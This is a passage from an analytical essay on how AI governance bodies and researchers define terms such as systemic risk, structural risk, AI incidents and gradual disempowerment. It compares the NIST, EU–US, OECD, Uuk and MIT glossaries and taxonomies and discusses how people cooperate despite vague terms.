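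The order of events therefore matters a lot. If mass unemployment arrives in year 8 and the government can't replace its soldiers with machines until year 15, protesters have seven years in which soldiers might refuse to shoot them. If the automated army comes first, protesters have no such period. Neither side shows which order is more likely.

People also need a reason to revolt, and relative disempowerment might not give them one. Jedlička responds with reactance theory, which explains in psychological terms why people resist when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom. But people may not feel that they are losing any freedom. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering chats received favourable ratings. This finding concerns individuals rather than politics, but it suggests that people sometimes welcome influence that might harm them.

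Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that resistance is common than that it works. He admits that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. These concessions bring his position closer to the views he criticises. He calls the gradual scenarios implausible as they stand but doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

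Someone convinced by Kulveit and colleagues would seek international limits on AI while people still have the power to enforce them. Jedlička mainly recommends scenarios with several possible paths, but he also suggests that redistribution and protected roles for people could prevent the worst conflicts. Someone who shared his view could also support unions and countries that want to try their own rules.

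If the protections that unions win survive several years of competition from firms without them, corrective feedback is stronger than Kulveit and colleagues expect. If the work moves to those firms instead, the unions' apparent success will only have changed where people lose their jobs.

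## Have shared glossaries and taxonomies settled the meanings?

A shared glossary could spare people disputes that are only about words, though it couldn't settle a disagreement between a union and an employer about what competition does to jobs. Several public bodies have been working on such glossaries since 2022. The European Union and the United States have published a joint list, and the OECD has defined AI incidents and hazards, but neither has an entry for any of the five terms. Researchers have also built taxonomies, which sort harms or risks into categories, but a taxonomy can put several meanings of a word under one heading without choosing between them.

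### Several definitions for one word

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a glossary for "trustworthy and responsible" AI in early 2022. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) explains how the team built it. The team had defined about 150 terms by early May, and its list had grown to about 500 by the autumn. They allowed up to five definitions per term, taken from standards, research papers, textbooks and sometimes journalism. When they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used one for a similar term.

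By March 2023 the glossary had 511 terms with at least one definition, and 218 of these had two or more. Atherton and colleagues write that the glossary's aim is to make people aware of the meanings in use, "not to declare one specific meaning".

Listing competing definitions side by side is a good way to expose verbal disputes. If a glossary put Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk next to the AI Act's, a bank supervisor and a technology lawyer could see at once why they had misunderstood each other. But each could go on using their own definition, and a regulator could hardly let companies choose among five definitions of what they must report.

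In December 2023, a NIST official said it was difficult but important for everyone to have "the same understanding" of terms such as bias, according to Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023). A glossary that lists several definitions of a term can show people that they don't share an understanding of it, but can't give them one. According to NIST's *Glossary* page, the spreadsheet of definitions is a beta version, and a final version will be released later.

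### What the EU and the US left pending

The EU and the US tried to agree on single definitions through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for cooperation on technology policy. The council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defines 65 terms. The list came out with a joint statement on 31 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*.

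The experts could often borrow definitions for technical words. For example, they took their definition of supervised learning from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts and terminology. Engineers can agree on what supervised learning is even if they disagree about what anyone owes to the people it affects.

The experts chose terms mainly by asking whether each was essential to understanding a "risk-based approach" to AI and whether a definition would help the two sides cooperate. Although "risk" seems to meet both criteria, they put it on a list of 41 pending terms, along with "harm", "incident" and "artificial intelligence", because lawmakers or other institutions were still defining them. This was prudent, since a definition from May 2023 might have contradicted the AI Act a year later. But it left "harm" undefined, even though the experts used the word in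 their definition of robustness, while they did define less central terms such as "chatbot".

Two of their entries come close to the five terms, and one of these is "socio-technical system". The American proposal was about how people interact with technology in society. The final definition comes from a book by Gry Hasselbalch, one of the experts who worked on the 2024 edition. The definition begins by claiming that "technology is always part of society" and that the reverse is also true. The entry is too broad to help anyone decide what the word excludes.

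The other entry is "systemic bias". The American side proposed defining it as institutions favouring some social groups over others. Under this definition, the bias could occur without conscious prejudice, because most people follow existing rules. That is close to what Young meant by structural injustice. The final version drops the remark about prejudice and describes a consistent social structure of harmful bias that institutions, culture and technology reinforce. Neither version uses "systemic" to refer to the collapse of a system or to how advanced a model is.

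In April 2024 the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council issued a second edition of its AI glossary, with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. The date comes from the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), which covers the ministerial meeting for which experts prepared the edition. The experts had received 34 contributions from outsiders they asked for comments. Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus, but a lack of comments is weak evidence of agreement, especially with so few contributions.

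The experts also set aside comments about pending terms, so a definition of "harm" submitted in a comment would not have influenced the result. They did define a few pending terms, including "deep fake", for which they used the AI Act. "Risk" and "harm" still have no entry, even though the AI Act defines risk.

One of the amendments changed what counts as harmful bias. In 2023, harmful AI bias meant "systematic and repeatable errors" that create unfair outcomes. In 2024, bias became different treatment of different groups, which is harmful if it has negative effects such as unfair outcomes. In one version of the earlier example, the landlord's model makes no errors but rejects 30% of applicants from Southside and only 10% from Northside. That model isn't harmfully biased under the 2023 definition, because it makes no errors, but it could be under the 2024 definition.

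### Incidents, hazards and disasters

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has defined some of the basic words. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which draws on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws, distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could plausibly happen. A power grid that AI helps to control can illustrate the main terms.

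| OECD term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Developing or using AI, or a malfunction, could plausibly lead to an incident | An engineer stops a faulty command just in time |
| AI incident | It directly or indirectly leads to harm | A city loses power for an hour |
| Serious AI incident | The harm is severe, such as a death | A patient on a ventilator dies during the power cut |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope | A region has no power for weeks, and its hospitals close |

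There is also a "serious AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

These definitions leave some room for slow and collective harm. An incident can be a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents may add up to a serious one. If a welfare agency's software underpaid 50,000 families by a few euros a week, each error might look trivial, but after three years the errors together could amount to a serious incident.

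A hazard can also be a "circumstance", so this definition covers competitive pressure more easily than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which mentions only events and activities. For example, two companies could create an AI hazard by skipping safety tests because each fears competition from the other, as long as an incident was a plausible result.

None of this amounts to a definition of the five terms. The table shows the closest entries in the two lists.

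| Term | EU–US list | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | None | "AI hazard", if it includes competitive pressure |
| Systemic risk (finance sense) | None | "Serious AI hazard", if it could disrupt a whole society |
| Systemic risk (AI Act sense) | None | "Serious AI hazard", but for any AI system |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | None |
| Structural injustice | "Systemic bias" | "AI incident", if it harms a community or violates rights |
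| Sociotechnical harm | "Socio-technical system" | "AI incident", whatever the social conditions |

Gradual disempowerment fits the definitions of "AI incident" and "AI disaster" worst. An AI disaster has to disrupt a society's functioning, but relative disempowerment could happen in a society that works smoothly. It might not even qualify as an incident unless someone counted the loss of influence as harm to a community or a violation of rights.

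Some of the same people worked on more than one of these efforts, so the gaps don't seem to come from a lack of contact. Elham Tabassi of NIST co-chaired the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, and Reva Schwartz co-wrote the guide to NIST's glossary. Both also worked on the EU–US list. They could agree on a great deal, but governments still wanted to make some decisions themselves. Perset and Aranda write that each jurisdiction may decide which incidents and hazards to include and may define seriousness differently.

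### Did a report mistake harms for hazards?

In *Risks vs. Harms* (March 2025), Charlie Pownall and Maki Kanayama complained that the *International AI Safety Report* had described a taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. The taxonomy came from AIAAIC, which Pownall founded and Kanayama contributes to. They were defending their own organisation's work, but they also knew what it was supposed to classify.

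The mistake concerns one reference among more than a thousand, but it could mislead someone who relied on it. Suppose a minister's adviser wants to know whether facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests. A taxonomy of harms could help her organise the known cases. If she mistakes it for a taxonomy of hazards, she may conclude that such arrests are only hypothetical.

Pownall and Kanayama found similar mix-ups elsewhere. They object that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. By most definitions this is a hazard, because a missing safeguard hurts nobody until something goes wrong. They also argue that a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell shouldn't list security breaches as harms, because a breach isn't harmful in itself.

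This objection is less convincing. If someone steals a patient's psychiatric records and never opens them, the patient may lose neither money nor reputation, but many people would say losing control of the records harms her. The OECD counts violations of human rights as harm, and this violation of her privacy could be one. So the disagreement may be about whether privacy matters for its own sake, which a clearer use of "harm" wouldn't resolve.

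Pownall and Kanayama's own definitions have problems too. They describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which excludes a 1% chance of a blackout, though the AI Act's definition counts that as a risk.

The OECD's definitions have similar difficulties. Perset and Aranda define risk by probability and severity, then include "AI-related risks" under hazards. Their scheme separates hazards by seriousness but not by likelihood, so an event with a 1 in 10 chance and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance might both be plausible enough to count as hazards. That difference could matter more to a regulator with ten inspectors than whether the events are called hazards or risks.

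Pownall and Kanayama also argue that companies prefer to talk about risk because it directs attention away from damage they have already done. A company could use the word this way, but it could also use a narrow idea of harm to avoid responsibility, for instance by arguing that it needn't fix a dangerous product because nobody has been hurt yet.

### Thirteen kinds of systemic risk

These glossaries left out systemic risk. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) tried to list everything that academics had described as a systemic risk. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents to check thoroughly. They kept 86 and identified in them 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk.

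The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The sources range from "terrorist access" to "advertising-driven models".

Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition but take systemic risk to mean "large-scale societal risks". This leaves out the Act's requirement that a risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. They searched even more broadly, for AI together with phrases such as "structural risk", "systemic harm", "existential risk" and "societal impact", so a relevant risk described under any of those names could end up in their taxonomy of systemic risks.

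The results reflect this. By the dates in their list, 36 of the 86 documents are from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT made general-purpose models familiar to the public. One is about the danger of finding an alien AI while searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, which isn't specific to a model that a company plans to sell in the EU.

The search also missed some important work. Uuk and colleagues excluded blogs, websites and magazines because they wanted to know how academics used the term. Neither Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article nor Clarke and Whittlestone's forum post is among the 86 documents, although "structural risk" was one of the search phrases. The search phrases didn't include "structural injustice", "sociotechnical harm" or "disempowerment".

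Material related to all five terms got in anyway.

| Term | Related material in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Structural risk | "Dangerous development races", a source of risk |
| Systemic risk (finance sense) | Financial instability, in the economy category |
| Systemic risk (AI Act sense) | The definition that the taxonomy starts from |
| Gradual disempowerment | "Capabilities that enable substitution of humans", a source of risk |
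| Structural injustice | Large-scale inequality, in the discrimination category |
| Sociotechnical harm | Four passages from Shelby and colleagues |

The passages from Shelby and colleagues show how a term can change its meaning when it is used in a taxonomy. Shelby and colleagues wrote about harm that people experience when they live with algorithmic systems. Uuk and colleagues quote one of their passages, on political and civic harms, as an example of a type of systemic risk. The passage includes election interference, but also wrongful arrests and errors in court transcripts. A transcription error can ruin a defendant's life, but it would be a large-scale threat to society only if similar errors were common enough to affect how the courts worked.

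The other three passages appear as sources of systemic risk. One refers to the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of algorithmic systems, for which Shelby and colleagues cite an earlier work. In the same table, Uuk and colleagues quote a passage from Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the Individual* that uses almost the same words. The idea in one probably came from the other, but a reader might think the researchers reached it independently. The repetition matters little here, because the taxonomy doesn't rank risks by how many papers mention them. It would matter if someone used the quotations to measure how widely researchers agree.

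Uuk and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call the taxonomy a first version based on a rapid review, and they don't judge how plausible any of the risks are. A broad search is useful to an official who is starting a list of risks and mainly worries about missing one, but less useful to a company that needs to know what the AI Act requires it to assess.

The EU's Code of Practice, published eight months later, specifies four risks that correspond roughly to only four of the thirteen categories: warfare, control, security and information. Academics and regulators therefore produced very different lists, even though both started from the AI Act's definition.

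Uuk and colleagues also conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event. That describes many risks on their list, but it describes a cyberattack or a bank run poorly. The conclusion partly reflects the decision to search for "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk".

### Who caused it, on purpose or not, and when?

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collects risks from other people's classifications. The first release, in 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents, and the team has added more since. Peter Slattery, who led the repository, and Risto Uuk worked on both projects.

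The repository sorts each risk by cause and by subject. The classification by cause covers whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each of these questions has an "other" option for unclear cases. The classification by subject has seven domains, including misinformation, privacy and security, and malicious use.

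In the earlier example, firms replace their clerks with software because their rivals are doing the same. Humans make the decision and expect the job losses, which come after deployment. But the codes would be the same for a single manager who dismissed his clerks out of spite. The two cases differ in the competition, which the codes leave out because it is neither a human nor an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made much the same complaint about the categories of accident and misuse.

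Competition does appear in the repository, but as a subject. The domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms includes competitive dynamics, concentration of power, inequality and declining job quality. Unfair discrimination is in a different domain, along with toxic content. No code identifies structural harms, so a researcher who wanted to find all of them would have to search several domains and read the entries.

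This may be the right choice for a database. Two people can usually agree on whether an entry is about jobs or privacy, but they would often disagree on whether its cause was mainly structural. Clarke himself came to doubt that anyone could say what "mostly" structural would mean. A code that people applied differently would make the database less reliable. But the lack of a code for structural causes doesn't mean that they are rare among the entries.

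### Comparable evidence

A shared vocabulary would make it easier to compare evidence from different countries. Without common definitions, a country that records every chatbot insult could look more dangerous than one that records only deaths. The OECD wrote its definitions partly to make such comparisons easier, and published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) a year later.

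But countries that share a definition can still count incidents differently. In the case of the ten employers whose shared model wrongly rejects the same 2,000 people, one country might report a single incident because there was one faulty model. Another might report ten, one for each employer, and others might count each person and report 2,000, or each rejection and report 20,000. All of these could fit the OECD's definition, since an incident can be one event or a series. To compare their figures, the countries would also need a shared rule for counting.

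A shared taxonomy would also need a rule for sorting harms into its categories. Perset and Aranda explain that harm to an election may count as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere. If AI-generated messages sent voters in two countries to the wrong polling stations, one country could count the event as infrastructure disruption and the other as harm to communities.

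Statisticians could solve both problems without defining structural injustice, by recording the date, the system, the number of people affected and what happened to them. A follower of Young could then look for groups that appear repeatedly, and a bank supervisor could look for failures that spread from one institution to another.

### Enforceable law

The case for fixed meanings is stronger in law, because people need to know what they can be punished for. A company that could face a large fine can reasonably ask which risks it has to assess.

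But a legal definition only has to work within its own law. EU law has separate approaches to systemic risk for financial stability, online platforms and AI models. This is confusing for anyone who reads all three, but each regulator can still enforce its own rules. If the EU imposed the AI Act's definition on its financial regulators, they would need a new name for the danger that the banking system might collapse.

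Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, mostly concerns other contested terms, such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI". He distinguishes definitions for technical research, for studying effects on society and for regulation. A definition that works well for one purpose can work badly for another. For instance, a lawyer can check a model against the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the threshold is of little use to a sociologist studying who will lose their job.

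Legal meanings also tend to spread. Uuk and colleagues chose the AI Act's definition partly because they expected it to set a precedent around the world. If they are right, researchers may increasingly call a risk systemic only when an advanced model makes it worse. That would make it easier to compare research with legal duties. But research on systemic risk could then overlook older and simpler systems, such as a program that scores borrowers, even if half the banks in a country depended on them.

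A meaning fixed too early could also be hard to correct. The EU–US experts describe standards as the results of negotiation, which are difficult to change once institutions have adopted them. They drew loosely on the work of Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how classifications affect the people who have to use them. If the largest companies are also the best represented in a negotiation, a definition that suits them could last for decades.

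### Cooperation without agreement

Star had earlier shown that people can work together without agreeing on what they are doing. In 1989, she and James Griesemer published a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of Californian nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. They all helped build the same collection.

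Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things like the specimens, maps and forms, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. A trapper could sell a dead squirrel, and the director could use it as evidence about the animals of a particular valley.

"Systemic risk" may work similarly in the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that disagreed about who was to blame for unemployment could still accept a chapter about jobs under that heading. They might never have published anything if they had first had to agree on why markets replace workers.

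Cooperation at the museum also depended on the director's standard instructions, which required collectors and trappers to record where and when they had found each animal. Without these details, the squirrel would have been nearly useless to him. Similarly, if one agency reports only "structural harm" from a hiring model, another can't tell whether to look for a shared supplier, a history of discrimination or a price war. So the museum example supports a common form for reporting incidents more than it supports leaving every word open.

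### When experts can't agree on a risk

The "convergence problem" that Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe is harder to avoid, because experts from different fields can disagree about a risk even when they share a definition.

People who define systemic risk in the same way can still disagree on whether a platform has done enough about it. Suppose a video platform changes its algorithm to show teenagers fewer videos about extreme dieting. A computer scientist finds that teenagers now see 30% fewer of them. A psychologist surveys the teenagers and finds that they feel no better about their bodies. A lawyer thinks the platform still violates children's rights, because it continues to recommend the videos to the most vulnerable teenagers.

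A glossary wouldn't help the regulator here, because she needs to decide what kind of evidence counts. She could, for instance, require that the most vulnerable teenagers see almost none of these videos, and the platform could then measure whether it had complied. The psychologist might still object, perhaps rightly, that the rule made nobody happier, but she and the regulator would know what they disagreed about.

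This also limits cooperation through boundary objects. Museum staff and trappers didn't have to reach a joint verdict on the squirrel, but a regulator has to decide whether to fine the platform, and using a word that each expert interprets differently only postpones that decision.

### Alliances that depend on a vague word

In *Conflationary Alliances*, Andrew Critch describes how people can form an alliance around a vague word. People have different ideas of justice, for example, but they can fight for it together because they agree that something called justice is very good. He thinks the same may be true of "safety" and "alignment". Such an alliance is under constant tension, because anyone who clarifies the word may discover that the members want different things.

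Greenblatt feared that "gradual disempowerment" was becoming such a word. "Systemic risk" may be another. A bank supervisor, a lawyer who works on discrimination and a scientist who worries about engineered pathogens could all sign a letter asking governments to reduce systemic risks from AI. Each would sign sincerely, with a different risk in mind, and the letter would have more signatures than any of them could collect alone.

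Critch compares these alliances to big tent politics and hopes to give readers more sympathy for people who seem to use concepts carelessly. He says he found no scholarly work on how such alliances behave, and invites readers to suggest some. Star and Griesemer's study would be a reasonable suggestion, although it describes a different situation. Members of Critch's alliances trust one another partly because they think they share a goal, while nobody at the museum needed to believe that trappers cared about evolution.

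That trust can fail when the alliance succeeds. Suppose the letter persuades a government to spend €100 million, and officials give €90 million of it to laboratories that test whether models can help with pathogens. The lawyer may feel that the others used her name to get money for something else. If the three had agreed beforehand how to divide the money, she could have accepted a small share or refused to sign.

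Critch tries not to build alliances on such confusion unless he is willing to say openly that members may mean different things by the word. The signatories could say so by adding a paragraph that lists the three problems separately. They might lose some supporters who care about only one of the problems. But officials would know what they were being asked to fund, and the lawyer could later show them that the request had covered discrimination.
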